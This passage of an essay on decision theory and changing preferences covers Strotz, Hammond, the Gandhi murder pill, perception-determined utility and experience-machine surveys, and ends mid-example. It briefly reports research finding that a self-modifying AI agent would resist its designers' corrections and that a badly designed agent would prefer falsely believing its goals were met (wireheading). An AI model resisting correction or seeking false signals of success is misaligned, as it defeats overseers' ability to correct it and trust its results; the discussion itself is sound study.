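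This pill does two things, and he would have good reason to refuse the second whatever he thought about crickets, since he presumably cares about his friends. So suppose that it removes only the disgust, and that eating a cricket without the pill would be as bad for him as losing $50. If he minds only the disgust, eating the cricket won't be bad for him after the pill, so the offer is worth $30 and he should take it. If he is a strict vegetarian who minds eating an animal and wouldn't be disgusted, the pill changes nothing that matters to him, so the offer is worth $30 − $50 = −$20 and he should refuse.

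Both men say "I don't want to eat a cricket", and both would turn down $30 to eat one without the pill. But they have different utility functions, and the offer with the pill reveals the difference because it removes the disgust but still requires them to eat the cricket.

### Predicting with one function and scoring with another

Judging by present preferences doesn't mean pretending that they will last. The angel's victim would make a serious mistake if she went on to the second choice expecting to pick A. She has to predict what she will do with her later preferences and then evaluate the result with her present ones. If d is the decision she faces now, its value is:

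EU(d) = Σ P(o | d) × U_now(o)

The probabilities have to take account of what she will choose later, using the utility function that d leaves her with. The rival rule uses the same probabilities but replaces U_now with that later function. Applied to the angel's offer, with 6 as the utility of taking C, the possibilities are:

| Function that predicts the second choice | Function that scores the outcome | Value of going on | What happens |
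| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | Present | 10, for A | she goes on and ends up with B |
| Later | Present | 2, for B | she takes C |
| Later | Later | 10, for B | she goes on and ends up with B |

Economists call the chooser in the top row naive and the one in the middle row sophisticated. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, write a consumer's preferences in the first and second periods as U(1) and U(2). A sophisticated consumer uses U(2) to predict what she will do in the second period, then uses U(1) to choose what to do in the first.

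The idea goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who asked in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) whether someone who makes the best plan by today's standards will keep to it. In general he won't, even if his tastes stay the same and nothing unexpected happens, because the weight he gives to a pleasure may depend on how far away it is. Suppose he multiplies a pleasure by 0.5 if it is a year away and by 0.4 if it is two years away. He can have a pleasure of 10 next year or one of 15 the year after. Today these are worth 5 and 6, so he plans to wait. A year later the first is immediate and worth 10, while the second is still a year away and worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so he abandons the plan.

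Strotz showed that the conflict disappears if a person discounts every future date at the same constant rate. With a factor of 0.8 a year, for example, the later pleasure is worth more both times, 9.6 to 8 and then 12 to 10. Someone who realizes that his discounting doesn't have this form has two options. He can precommit, by removing his later choices or arranging a penalty for changing course. Strotz begins his paper with the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and ignore his pleas. Someone who can't precommit can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow.

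Taking C is the best plan of this kind for the angel's victim. If she could bind herself to take A, going on would be worth 10 to her instead of 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* treats such situations as part of a wider problem, in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems to suit her concerns well.

The economist Peter Hammond extended Strotz's analysis to changing tastes in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). His potential addict would most like to try a drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. Once he has tried the drug, however, he will want to continue. These three outcomes correspond, in order, to A, C and B, and the drug changes his preferences as the angel does. A naive chooser tries the drug, confident that he will stop, while a sophisticated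 one abstains.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves matching results for artificial agents that can rewrite their own utility functions or the policies by which they choose actions. An agent that scores the future with whatever function it will then have does best to adopt one that gives everything the maximum score. A chess program built this way would rewrite its function so that losing scored as high as winning. An agent that scores with its present function, but doesn't foresee how rewriting itself will change its behaviour, is indifferent to rewriting and may damage itself by accident. An agent that scores with its present function and does foresee how its behaviour will change makes only harmless changes, after which its actions are still the best ones by its original function. The proof assumes that the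 agent knows what each modification does, that neither its utilities nor its beliefs about its environment depend on the modifications, and that nobody else alters it. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It also doesn't correct a badly designed original function, and Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct it.

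### One per cent at a time

Present preferences can look like a poor defence against gradual change. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Gandhi refuses an offer of $1 million to become a murderer. He then gets an offer of $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by one percentage point. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again.

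Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 points less reluctant, but no more. The original Gandhi takes five pills, intending to stop at 95. But the Gandhi at 95 decides about the sixth pill, and he is comfortable with dropping to 90. This repeats until he is killing everyone in sight. The essay recommends a "Schelling fence", a dividing line that he commits in advance not to cross. For example, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he ever takes a sixth pill.

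These Gandhis judge by their present preferences, but they predict naively, because each assumes he will stop where he now wants to. Sophisticated Gandhis do much better. Suppose each one takes a pill exactly when he foresees that he will end up no more than 5 points below his present level. A Gandhi with 5 points or fewer goes all the way to zero. At 6 he refuses, because another pill would eventually take him to zero, which is 6 points down. From 7 to 11, he takes pills until he reaches 6. At 12 he refuses again, because another pill would eventually take him to 6.

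The stopping places are therefore the multiples of 6. The original Gandhi starts at 100, takes four pills, and stops at 96 with $4 million. He doesn't need a fence, though a reliable one would let him earn a fifth million. But this result depends on every Gandhi reasoning correctly about all those below him, and a real person who doubts that would be wise to build the fence.

### When the present self seems wrong

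*Reasons and Persons* describes an addictive drug that at first seems to support judging the change by present preferences. If you accept an injection, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. Neither the desire nor the injections give any pleasure. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and you will always have a supply. If satisfying a desire always made life better, you would gain something every morning, but Parfit expects that most people would not welcome the addiction.

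A strong desire is not the same as a preference between complete courses of events. The difference matters if the addict in the example had her first injection last night. Her strongest desire this morning is for the drug, so siding with her present self seems to mean refusing a cure. But Parfit distinguishes particular desires from global ones, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about one's whole life. An addict can crave the drug every morning and still prefer a life without the addiction, and a utility function over whole lives represents that preference.

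Some drugs might change the global preference too. The addict would then have no reason, by her present standards, to take the cure, just as someone who took the murder pill last week would have no reason to take an antidote. This is uncomfortable, but we should expect it if being rational means pursuing one's aims effectively, whether or not those aims are good.

The LessWrong contributor erratio compares Gandhi with a depressed man who refuses a pill that would cure him. If Gandhi may refuse because he dislikes what he would become, perhaps the depressed man may as well. If the man refuses because he thinks that life is hopeless and that the cure would only stop him seeing it, his refusal rests on a belief of the kind depression is known to distort. Correcting that belief wouldn't involve changing what he ultimately wants. But if he would still refuse with accurate beliefs, his present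 preferences count against the cure. Whether other people should treat him anyway is a separate question from what is rational for him.

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people always have present preferences to judge by. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes someone at breakfast in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which the diner likes, and durian, which the diner has never tasted. Some people find durian repulsive and others call it the king of fruits. Paul thinks the diner can't give a value to tasting it, because she can't know what it is like until she tries it. The diner can just experiment, but Paul thinks the same problem arises when people decide whether to have a first child, since nobody can know in advance what it is like to love the particular child they will have.

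Someone who wants enjoyment can partly avoid this problem by relying on other people's experience. If four in ten people with tastes like hers get 10 points of enjoyment from durian and the rest get none, her expected enjoyment is 4 points, so she should have the pineapple if it would give her 6. She can work this out without imagining the taste of durian, but she needs to know how much other people enjoy it and whether they resemble her. Ana doesn't have this problem with the pill, because she already knows how much she enjoys chocolate and the pill is supposed to give her the same amount of enjoyment.

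Paul's harder case is a woman who loves her child-free life and has no wish for children. Everyone tells her that parents come to think parenthood is the best way to live, and all the research supports this. She now gives parenthood a low utility, but as a parent she would give it a very high one. Paul argues that if she maximizes utility by following the evidence, she has to give up her present self for a different one, and that being rational can therefore involve a kind of self-alienation.

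This woman has two reasons. She thinks she wouldn't be happy as a parent, and she also thinks it isn't the life she wants to live. The evidence bears on the first reason. If that were her only reason, she should change her mind, like someone who discovers that she would like durian after all, and her present preferences would support the decision. But if she wants a child-free life for its own sake, the evidence isn't relevant to that preference. Judged by her present preferences, she may reasonably stay as she is, even if she fully accepts that she would be content as a parent.

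The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He thinks a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves give to each outcome. Including past selves could explain why someone feels bound to finish a project she made sacrifices for when she was younger, even though she has lost interest in it.

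Setting past selves aside, suppose the woman in Paul's example now rates a child-free life 8 and parenthood 2. If she becomes a parent, she will rate parenthood 10, and if she stays child-free, she will still rate that life 8. If her later self's ratings get a weight of w and her present self's get 1 − w, parenthood scores 2(1 − w) + 10w = 2 + 8w, and staying child-free scores 8. She should have the child only if w is more than three quarters. Weighting both selves seems more reasonable than ignoring either, and it explains why people find such decisions hard.

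The same method has trouble with Gandhi. Suppose he now assigns the results of taking the murder pill a utility of −1,000, his later self would assign them 10, and both assign refusing it 0. The method favours taking the pill only if his later self has more than 99 per cent of the weight. But multiplying all the later self's utilities by a thousand, so that he assigns those results 10,000, would leave his preferences the same. The method would then favour taking the pill if his later self had a little over 9 per cent of the weight.

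One could put the old and new preferences on a common scale by using a preference that the pill doesn't change, such as how much Gandhi minds toothache. That would make the average meaningful, but if the later Gandhi enjoyed murder enough on that scale, his preference could outweigh the present Gandhi's objection. Anyone who thinks that Gandhi should refuse the pill however much he would enjoy killing has to give the later self no weight. If Ana wants only enjoyment, she doesn't need to choose the weights. Her present and later selves give the same utility to a bowl of vanilla that she will love, so any weighted average equals that utility.

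## Whether utility depends on the world or on the agent's mind

If Ana wants dessert only for the enjoyment, her utility function for desserts can take her experience as its input rather than the food. Some people think every utility function has to work like this, because people can choose only with their own minds. On that view, a father wants his daughter to be safe only as a means to feeling that she is safe.

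In *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009), Peter de Blanc calls a utility function perception-determined if its value depends only on the signals the agent's mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is one example. A function that counts living humans is not perception-determined, because the count can change without the agent noticing.

### The mind that chooses and the mind that results

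De Blanc reports an argument for perception-determined utility, which he rejects:

1. The outside world affects a person's decisions only through the state of her mind.
2. Her utility function must therefore take states of mind as its inputs, and not states of the world.

Therefore, when she chooses between outcomes, she can compare only the experiences she expects to have.

Premise 1 is plausible. If Ana believes the shop is open, she will set off for it whether or not it is. Once we know everything about her mind, the real opening hours don't help us predict her decision.

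People who accept the conclusion can apply it even to someone who says he would die to save others, by replying that he must expect enough satisfaction in his last moments to outweigh the rest of his life. De Blanc doubts that anyone could feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments. He suspects, though he doesn't claim to have a good reference, that brains record pleasure and pain with something like tally marks, which makes very high counts impossible.

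His main objection is to the logic. To calculate a plan's expected utility, a person predicts the futures it might lead to and gives each one a number. She does all of this in her present mind, as premise 1 requires. Each prediction includes her own later mind, and someone with a perception-determined utility function calculates the number from that part alone. But the rest of the prediction is in her present mind too, so she could equally well base the number on how many people that future contains, or how many of them have ice cream cones. Her preferences would still satisfy the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set for rational choice between lotteries.

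The argument is therefore confused, because Premise 1 is about the mind that makes the decision, while the conclusion is about the mind the person expects to have afterwards.

Suppose Ana can send thirty ice creams to a school she will never hear from. They will arrive frozen with probability 0.9 and melt with probability 0.1. If she values each child getting an ice cream at one unit, sending them is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, ignoring the cost. She will feel equally generous whether they arrive frozen or melt, so a perception-determined function assigns both futures the same utility. Someone with that function might still send the ice creams to feel generous, but she would be just as satisfied with a bad courier as with a good one, provided she believed it was good.

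One commenter under de Blanc's post objects that this doesn't refute perception-determined utility, because an agent could coherently care only about how many paperclips it sees. That is correct, but de Blanc only needs to show that a utility function doesn't *have* to be perception-determined. Whether a particular person's utility function is perception-determined depends on what she wants.

### Two pills for a dying friend

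Another comment under the post describes a choice that separates the two kinds of function. Your best friend is dying, and you can use only one of two pills. If he swallows pill A, he recovers, but he gives off a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you never meet again. If you swallow pill B, he dies, but you remain convinced that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

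Suppose that believing he is well, with the conversations, is worth 4 to you as an experience, and that his life is worth 10.

| Choice | What happens to him | What you believe | Only your experience counts | Only his life counts | Both count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pill A | he lives | he is dead | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pill B | he dies | he is alive | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The commenter assumes you will choose pill A, and concludes that you want your friend to be healthy, not just to believe he is. If you choose A, your utility function can't be perception-determined. Choosing B would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because someone who valued the experience at 12 and her friend's life at 10 would choose B even though she cared a great deal whether he lived.

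A defender of perception-determined utility could say that you choose A because the thought of choosing B is unbearable. But the horror would last only until you swallowed the pill, and years of contentment would follow. Someone who cared only about her future experiences should accept that brief horror. The defender also has to explain why the thought is so painful, and the obvious explanation is that you already care whether your friend lives.

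One reader objects that a hallucination you could never tell from your friend would be as much a person as he is. Pill B would then create someone as well as let someone die, which would complicate the choice. We can avoid the problem by stipulating that the hallucinated friend is no more conscious than a character in a dream.

As a harsher test, a commenter asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if a drug then made you forget it and you could never find out. Unlike the murder pill, the drug would leave you opposed to murder but unaware that you had committed one. If your utility function were perception-determined, you would probably agree for a large enough sum. Because a murderer might lie, the commenter revises the question to be about what you would do, not what you would say.

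### Wanting to succeed and wanting to think so

Someone who cares about the world can still choose as if only her experiences mattered, if she applies her utility function to what she expects to perceive instead of to the state of the world she expects. In *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, JGWeissman (2010) imagines an agent with a program that calculates how good the state of the universe is, given what the agent knows. The agent chooses the action after which it expects the program to give the highest result.

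The problem appears when an action would give the agent false beliefs. Suppose a student wants to speak Italian well. A course would make her fairly good, which is worth 6 to her. A hypnotist could convince her that she was fluent, which would be worth 10 if it were true, but her Italian would remain at a level worth 2. If she picks the option she will rate highest afterwards, she compares 10 with 6 and goes to the hypnotist. If she rates the results she predicts with her current utility function, she compares 2 with 6 and takes the course.

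The two rules can be written as follows, where d is a decision, o is an outcome, and b(o) is what the agent will believe the outcome to be:

Expected utility = Σ P(o | d) × U(o)

Expected perception of utility = Σ P(o | d) × U(b(o))

When the agent's later beliefs will be accurate, b(o) is the same as o and the rules give the same result. JGWeissman notes that a designer might therefore expect the faulty rule to work. An agent that follows the faulty rule would rather falsely believe it had achieved its goals than achieve them, a problem known as wireheading.

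The faulty rule would also make you choose the wrong pill for your friend. Suppose your utility function depends only on his life, with a value of 10 if he lives and 0 if he dies. After pill A you will believe he is dead and calculate 0, while after pill B you will believe he is alive and calculate 10. The rule favours B, even though your utility function contains nothing about your own experience. The angel changed its victim's utility function, but here yours stays the same and only the information you feed into it becomes false.

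### Evidence for an outcome

Another objection in the comments under de Blanc's post starts from the fact that an agent learns about the world only through its senses. It has to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before it can apply a utility function to that state. The commenter infers that utility functions can accept only sense data as inputs, so any function of the world that an agent can calculate is really a function of its perceptions.

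This runs together the evidence for an outcome and the outcome itself. A doctor may have to rely on a thermometer to tell whether her patient's fever has gone. She still wants the fever to go, and not just the reading to fall, so she doesn't put the thermometer in cold water. In a calculation of expected utility, her evidence e helps to determine the probabilities:

EU(d) = Σ P(o | d, e) × U(o)

The commenter is right that if we fix the doctor's utility function, her choice depends on what she has perceived. But those perceptions are past and present, whereas a perception-determined function evaluates her *future* ones. Two people could have exactly the same evidence about the pills and the dying friend and still choose differently, one A and the other B, because their utility functions differ.

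If you care about something other than experience, you may never know how well things have gone by your own standards. After pill A, for example, you would never learn that your friend was alive. An agent that learns by trial and error needs some signal of success that it can observe, which may be one reason why some theorists assume that utility depends on perceptions. A commenter says that artificial intelligence researchers who assume this do so to prove theorems, not because they are confused. He cites Marcus Hutter's work as an example, and says Jürgen Schmidhuber managed without the assumption in his Gödel machine.

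The same commenter later pointed out that a newer paper by Daniel Dewey, whom de Blanc had advised, used utility functions determined by perception without proving any theorems. The reply was that such functions don't describe human values well. An assumption that makes an artificial agent easier to study isn't evidence about what people want.

### The experience machine

The best-known thought experiment on this subject is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists offer to put you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as a reason to think that more matters to us than how our lives feel from the inside. In a second version, published in 1989 and quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*,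 friendly aliens offer the machines to everybody, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Once inside, you don't remember choosing the machine.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers reports giving Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, 66 of whom preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description of the machine, and 29 per cent of their participants accepted it. When they offered a pill that provided pleasant experiences instead, 53 per cent accepted.

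Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story. In the version The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard told some participants that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

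Both sets of answers might reflect a general reluctance to change one's life. To reduce this effect, Weijers asked participants to advise a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had been in the machine. Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris was choosing between a much more enjoyable life and a real one. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which both lives would be equally happy.

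| Survey | The alternative to the machine | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weijers, Nozick's scenario | the participant's present life | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | the participant's present life | 29% |
| De Brigard, already in the machine | a real life in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, already in the machine | a real life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, advice to Boris | a real but less enjoyable life | 55% |
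| Rowland, advice to Boris | an equally enjoyable real life | 10% |

### Why people refuse the machine

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who turned down the machine in Weijers's survey rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Such refusals don't support Nozick's claim that people care about more than their experiences. But if we discard those 22 or so answers and keep every acceptance, refusals still outnumber acceptances by 44 to 13.

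Other students said they had responsibilities to other people. Philosophers in a survey by Guido Löhr gave similar reasons, such as not being able to ignore a husband and son. The encyclopedia treats these answers as a possible distortion, because Nozick's question is about what is good for the person choosing, and his story removes the need to look after anyone. That is a fair complaint for a theory of well-being, but these answers are some of the most useful for working out what goes into a utility function, because they suggest that people care about their families and not just about the experience of having one.

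De Brigard attributes much of the reluctance to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, illustrates it with a study in which students were given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. Only about 10 per cent did, although about half the students should have preferred the other gift, since the gifts were assigned at random.

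The Monaco result supports this explanation. A millionaire's life in Monaco would be real, and presumably more enjoyable than the life most participants knew, but half of them turned it down. Neither a love of reality nor of pleasure easily explains that. When De Brigard told participants only that life outside would be quite unlike the one they had known, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied group from two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

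De Brigard's groups were small, with 24 people in the prison version. His design also doesn't remove status quo bias, since it makes the machine the familiar option. *Experience machine experiments* reports Smith's suggestion that people may stay because they want to keep their existing relationships, which might be rational. If they think their friends are also people connected to machines, staying could show that they care about something outside their own experience.

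Weijers's version with Boris is better on this point. In an earlier round of his surveys, 45 of 93 students (48 per cent) thought a stranger should accept a place in the machine. When the stranger had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60 per cent) thought so. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Familiarity seems to matter, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

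The majority who recommended the machine to Boris need not think that only experience matters. Suppose a participant scores a life by its points of enjoyment and adds 5 points if it is real. She would score a machine life with 10 points of enjoyment at 10 and a real life with 4 at 9, so she would recommend the machine. If both lives had 6 points of enjoyment, she would score the real one at 11 and the machine one at 6. Rowland thinks many people hold such views. This would also help explain why far more of De Brigard's participants left the machine for Monaco than for prison.

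Rowland's survey is the most informative of these because it stipulated that reality and the machine would be equally enjoyable, just as an equally enjoyable banana told us more about Ben than a tastier one did. Of the 81 participants, 73 recommended reality. Seven of the eight who recommended the machine gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

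The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer someone who cares only about enjoyment should give. Rowland replies that such participants would have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 participants said it made no difference. Most of the 73 explained that reality matters in itself. These are good reasons to think that the missing option didn't create the result, though a survey that included it would be more convincing.

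Another worry is that respondents give up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so someone who is almost sure that only enjoyment matters may still choose the real life in case reality matters too. This makes the survey poor evidence of *how much* people care about reality. But such a person still gives reality some weight, so her choice doesn't follow from a utility function that depends only on perception.

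Hindriks and Douven's pill is a weaker test of whether utility depends on the world or on the mind. The encyclopedia points out that the pill, unlike the machine, makes people feel better without altering their perception of the world. Someone on the pill still meets her real friends and writes her own novel, so she can choose to take it even if she cares a great deal about both.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these surveys. Some participants who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently, and some philosophers have taken this as a sign that biases distort lay people's answers. Others replied that expert philosophers are immune to such biases, but Löhr presents evidence against this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes people's choices partly to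 bias, and adds that users of the virtual world Second Life find meaning there. But the other users are real people, so someone who values her friendships in Second Life may care about the people she meets there.

One person who knowingly chose pill A for her friend's sake would be enough to show that a utility function need not depend only on what the agent perceives. Even a perfect survey could only estimate how many people care about more than their experiences.

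### Can every want be a matter of taste?

The taste function suggests another way to argue that people want only a state of mind. Ben's utility depended on Taste(x), the enjoyment he got from a food x, and a pill could change Taste without changing what he ultimately wanted. Suppose we now treat all of a person's wants like this. Let y be a complete description of the world, and let U_p, her "practical" utility function, return how satisfied she is with it. Her "true" utility function, U_t, just gives higher numbers to more satisfaction:

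U(y) = U_t(U_p(y))

If changing Taste doesn't change Ben's utility function, then changing U_p apparently shouldn't change hers. A pill could make her as satisfied with her friend's death as she now is with his being alive, and she would lose nothing she ultimately wanted. Someone could then put U_t inside a third function, call satisfaction a mere means to whatever that function measures, and repeat the step indefinitely.

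The notation can't establish this, just as it couldn't for Taste. If we let U_t(x) = x, the formula is true of any utility function, including one that counts only living humans.

The word "satisfaction" is also ambiguous. It might mean a feeling, such as the relief of hearing that a friend is out of danger. In that case, the claim that people want only this feeling is substantial, and anyone who chooses pill A is a counterexample. The relief may also depend on already wanting the friend to live, as Butler argued about some pleasures. Alternatively, "satisfaction" might just mean the number that U_p assigns to an outcome. In that sense everyone prefers more satisfaction to less, but only because a higher number represents a stronger preference, so the friend's life is not a means to a higher number.

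Ben's snacks and a friend's life still differ in how the person now ranks the possible outcomes. We can replace the details of an outcome with a single measure, such as enjoyment, only if outcomes that score the same on that measure always have the same utility by her present preferences. To test this, we have to include outcomes in which a pill has changed her tastes or attitudes.

| Outcome | Enjoyment or satisfaction she will feel | Utility by her present preferences |
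| --- | --- | --- |
| Chocolate, with her present tastes | 10 | 10 |
| Vanilla, after a pill that makes her love it | 10 | 10 |
| Her friend lives, and she is glad | 10 | 10 |
| Her friend dies, and a pill makes her glad | 10 | 0 |

If Ana wants only enjoyment from dessert, the chocolate and the vanilla have the same utility because she enjoys them equally. A function of enjoyment captures everything she cares about here, so we can treat Taste as separate. Her friend's living or dying would give her the same satisfaction, but the two outcomes have different utilities, 10 and 0. No function can return both values for the same input, so her utility can't depend on satisfaction alone and must take into account whether he is alive.

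The same test would show whether Ana wanted chocolate partly for itself, because chocolate and vanilla that she enjoyed equally could then have different utilities. Her utility function would then need inputs besides enjoyment, even for dessert.

We have to apply the test to each want separately, because one relationship can involve wants of both kinds. Suppose a woman meets her friend for coffee every week. If the café ran out of coffee, she might gladly take a pill that made her enjoy tea as much. She might still refuse a pill that made her enjoy sitting alone as much as being with her friend.

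## Taste as a cause of preference and taste as something preferred

The traditional economic theory of the consumer takes tastes as given and assigns utility to the goods people buy, so it can't represent how Ana compares outcomes in which her tastes differ. In the 1960s and 1970s, some economists began to treat the demand for goods as derived from a demand for something further, such as flavour or enjoyment. Their formulas closely resemble the taste function, but this doesn't mean that people want chocolate only for what they get out of it. The philosopher and economist John Broome pointed out that some reasoning of this kind mistakenly treats whatever explains a preference as something the person prefers.

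### What people buy a chocolate bar for

Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) assumes that goods have or produce several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that consumers have preferences for those characteristics rather than for the goods. LibreTexts' textbook account, *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model*, uses fruit juices as an example. Grape juice is sweeter and less tart than orange juice and probably has more calories, so someone choosing between them is choosing between bundles of these characteristics.

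For chocolate, suppose a milk bar supplies 6 units of sweetness and 2 of cocoa flavour, while a dark bar supplies 2 of sweetness and 6 of cocoa flavour. If Ana buys m milk bars and d dark bars, then:

Sweetness = 6m + 2d

Cocoa flavour = 2m + 6d

U = sweetness × cocoa flavour

The bars cost the same and she can afford two. Two milk bars give her a utility of 12 × 4 = 48, and so do two dark ones, but one of each gives her 8 × 8 = 64. She therefore buys one of each, although her utility function has no term for variety. If a manufacturer then brings out a bar with 5 units of each characteristic at the same price, two of those give her 10 × 10 = 100, and she stops buying the old bars even though her utility function hasn't changed.

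Lancaster's model derives the want for a chocolate bar from the bar's sweetness and cocoa flavour. The swap pill would leave those characteristics unchanged but would change how Ana ranks them against the characteristics of vanilla, so in this model it would change her utility function. The model could keep that function the same only if it also included some input from the eater.

### Making enjoyment at home

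Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, supply that input. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behaviour differs. On their account a household resembles a small factory. It buys goods and combines them with its members' time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as music appreciation or social prestige, and only the commodities have utility. With chocolate as the good:

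U = U(Z, other commodities)

Z = f(X, t, S)

Z is the enjoyment of chocolate, X is the amount of chocolate, t is the time Ana spends eating it, and S is her skill at appreciating it, a form of what Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital".

In the simplest case, each bar yields a fixed amount of enjoyment g, so Z = g × X. If a bar costs p, a point of enjoyment costs p/g, which economists call its shadow price because no shop charges it. Suppose chocolate and vanilla both cost $2 a portion, and Ana gets 10 points from the chocolate and 4 from the vanilla. Enjoyment costs her 20 cents a point from chocolate and 50 cents from vanilla. The swap pill reverses these prices, so she buys vanilla afterwards for the same reason she buys chocolate now. Stigler and Becker explain advertising similarly. An advertisement persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that they get more enjoyment from each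 bar, which lowers the perceived price of enjoyment without changing their tastes.

Experience can change these prices too. The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that his taste stays the same while he gets better at listening, so that an hour of music yields more appreciation. Suppose practice similarly raises Ana's enjoyment from 5 points per piece of chocolate to 10, which halves the price of each point. She may then eat more chocolate or less, depending on how strongly she responds to the lower price. If she goes from 10 points of enjoyment a day to 30, she will eat three pieces instead of two. If she goes only to 15, she will eat one and a half.

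With heroin, exposure has the opposite effect, because each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If Ana reacted to chocolate this way, her enjoyment might fall from 10 points per piece to 5. Suppose she cuts back from 20 points a day to 15 because each point now takes twice as much chocolate. She then needs three pieces a day instead of two. An observer would think she had acquired a stronger taste for chocolate, but on this account her desire for enjoyment is the same as before, and she gets less enjoyment despite eating more.

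According to Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would ordinarily say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker can agree that people talk this way. They say their thesis can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between it and the usual view by seeing which is more productive. If their thesis proved very productive, that would be a reason to describe shoppers as if they bought enjoyment, but weaker evidence that Ana, in particular, wants chocolate only for the enjoyment.

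The model does assume, however, that people plan how skilled they will become at enjoying things. In it, young people spend extra time on music partly because it will make listening more rewarding later, and some people never try heroin because they foresee what it would do to them. Someone who makes such plans cares how good she will be at enjoying things, so she would pay for a pill that improved her palate. Stigler and Becker assume that people care about this, so their formula can't prove that they do.

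### Which properties matter at the moment

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List explain changes of preference without any production. In their model, a person attends to only some properties of her options, and the properties that move her at a given time make up her motivational state, M. Someone who has had gallstones, for example, may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

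She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She likes x at least as much as y in state M exactly when the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has:

x ≿_M y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither, and it works equally well with other food. Suppose that fruit salad is both, plain yoghurt is only healthy, chocolate cake is only sweet, and salted crackers are neither. The weighing relation is:

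{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

| Properties that move her | Her ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Sweetness and health | fruit salad, then yoghurt, then chocolate cake, then crackers |
| Sweetness only | fruit salad and chocolate cake tie, ahead of yoghurt and crackers |
| Health only | fruit salad and yoghurt tie, ahead of chocolate cake and crackers |
| Neither | all four tie |

Chocolate cake is tied for first when she cares only about sweetness and tied for last when she cares only about health, but the weighing relation is the same throughout. Dietrich and List justify this structure with two axioms. First, she is indifferent between things that don't differ in any property she currently cares about. Second, her preference between two things stays the same if she starts to care about a further property that neither has.

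The line {healthy} > {sweet} means that when she cares about both properties, she would rather have a food that is only healthy than one that is only sweet. It doesn't mean that she would rather care only about health than only about sweetness. The model doesn't rank motivational states, and M serves only to explain why she ranks the desserts as she does.

### Broome's semicolon

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, makes this distinction general. An object of preference is something a person ranks against alternatives, while a cause of preference is something that explains her ranking. He separates the two with a semicolon, as in U(x; t), where x is the object and t is the cause. If a change in x raises U, she prefers the new x to the old one, but a change in t that raises U doesn't show whether she likes the new t.

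His example is a person who wants both comfort, c, and excitement, e, and whose preferences between them depend on her age, t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Comfort gets more weight as she gets older. Another function represents exactly the same preferences:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

V is U multiplied by 100/t. At any one age, 100/t is a fixed positive number, so multiplying all her utilities by it doesn't change their order. But 100/t shrinks as she ages, so the two functions can move in opposite directions. Suppose a comfortable life has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and an exciting life has 10 units of comfort and 100 of excitement. In base 10, log 100 is 2 and log 10 is 1.

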